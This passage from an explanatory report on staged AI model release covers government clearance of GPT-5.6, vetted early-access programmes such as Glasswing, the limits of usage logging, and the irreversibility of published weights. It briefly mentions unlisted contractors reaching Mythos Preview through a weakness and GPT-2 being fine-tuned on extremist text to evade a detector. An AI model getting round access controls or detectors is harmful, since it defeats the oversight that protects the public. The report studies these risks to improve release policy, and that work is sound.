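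Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a general release after technical testing and talks with OpenAI, which set the release for July 9. The government's voluntary framework for early access was not ready, so there were no published criteria for who could join the preview or what would end it. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote critics who saw this as an informal licensing system, open to favouritism and with no right of appeal. Outsiders don't know which test result would have held GPT-5.6 back, so they can infer little from its clearance about how dangerous officials thought it was.

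### How much staging can catch

Early users usually reveal little about misuse, because the developer picks them for being trustworthy. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack. A random group of 5,000 would have a 95% chance of including no such person, and vetting would raise that chance. A public release to 100 million users would include about 1,000 of them. Trusted users are good at finding filters that block too much, which was one purpose of the GPT-5.6 preview, but a developer also needs people who try to get past the filters, to learn where they block too little.

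The choice of early users can also distort the feedback a developer gets. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that a wider range of people take part and testers need not fear losing access if they share unflattering results. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners itself and gave them credits to use the model. The government had a say in OpenAI's preview, but it was not the kind of neutral board the paper proposes.

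A developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of its use, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2, but it may still miss misuse. Anthropic requires customers to let it hold their Fable data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. But records help only if someone recognises the problem in them, and the contractors who reached Mythos Preview through a weakness were not on any list of users. In SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam warns that each added partner makes access harder to control and a failure more damaging.

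Rivals limit how long a stage can last. Anthropic forecast that they would take 6 to 12 months to catch up, which was too long on at least one measure, since OpenAI announced a model with similar exploit-writing scores 24 days later. That was 80 days after Glasswing began, less than the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. OpenAI's model came with safeguards, so attackers did not simply gain unrestricted access to an equivalent of Mythos Preview. But defenders still had less time than Anthropic had planned for, and they were repairing open-source software slowly.

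Despite these weaknesses, limited access has produced some results that would have been much worse to learn later. Partners repaired serious flaws while the public still had no access to the model. Anthropic learned that repairing flaws, rather than finding them, was holding defenders back, and that its model exaggerated how serious many flaws were. In September, Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. That could mean the programme has done little harm by publicising flaws, or that most of the flaws were never much use to attackers.

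Staging works best when the developer can go back a step. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the day the government ordered it to, but OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-2 after publishing the weights. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The model picked up each ideology fairly quickly, and its text became harder for an existing detector to recognise. Anyone with the weights could do the same later, using better methods than existed when OpenAI ran its tests.

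A developer can test a model on its own computers before publishing the weights, but a leak may cut this stage short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI tried this approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Careful research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks, months or even years.
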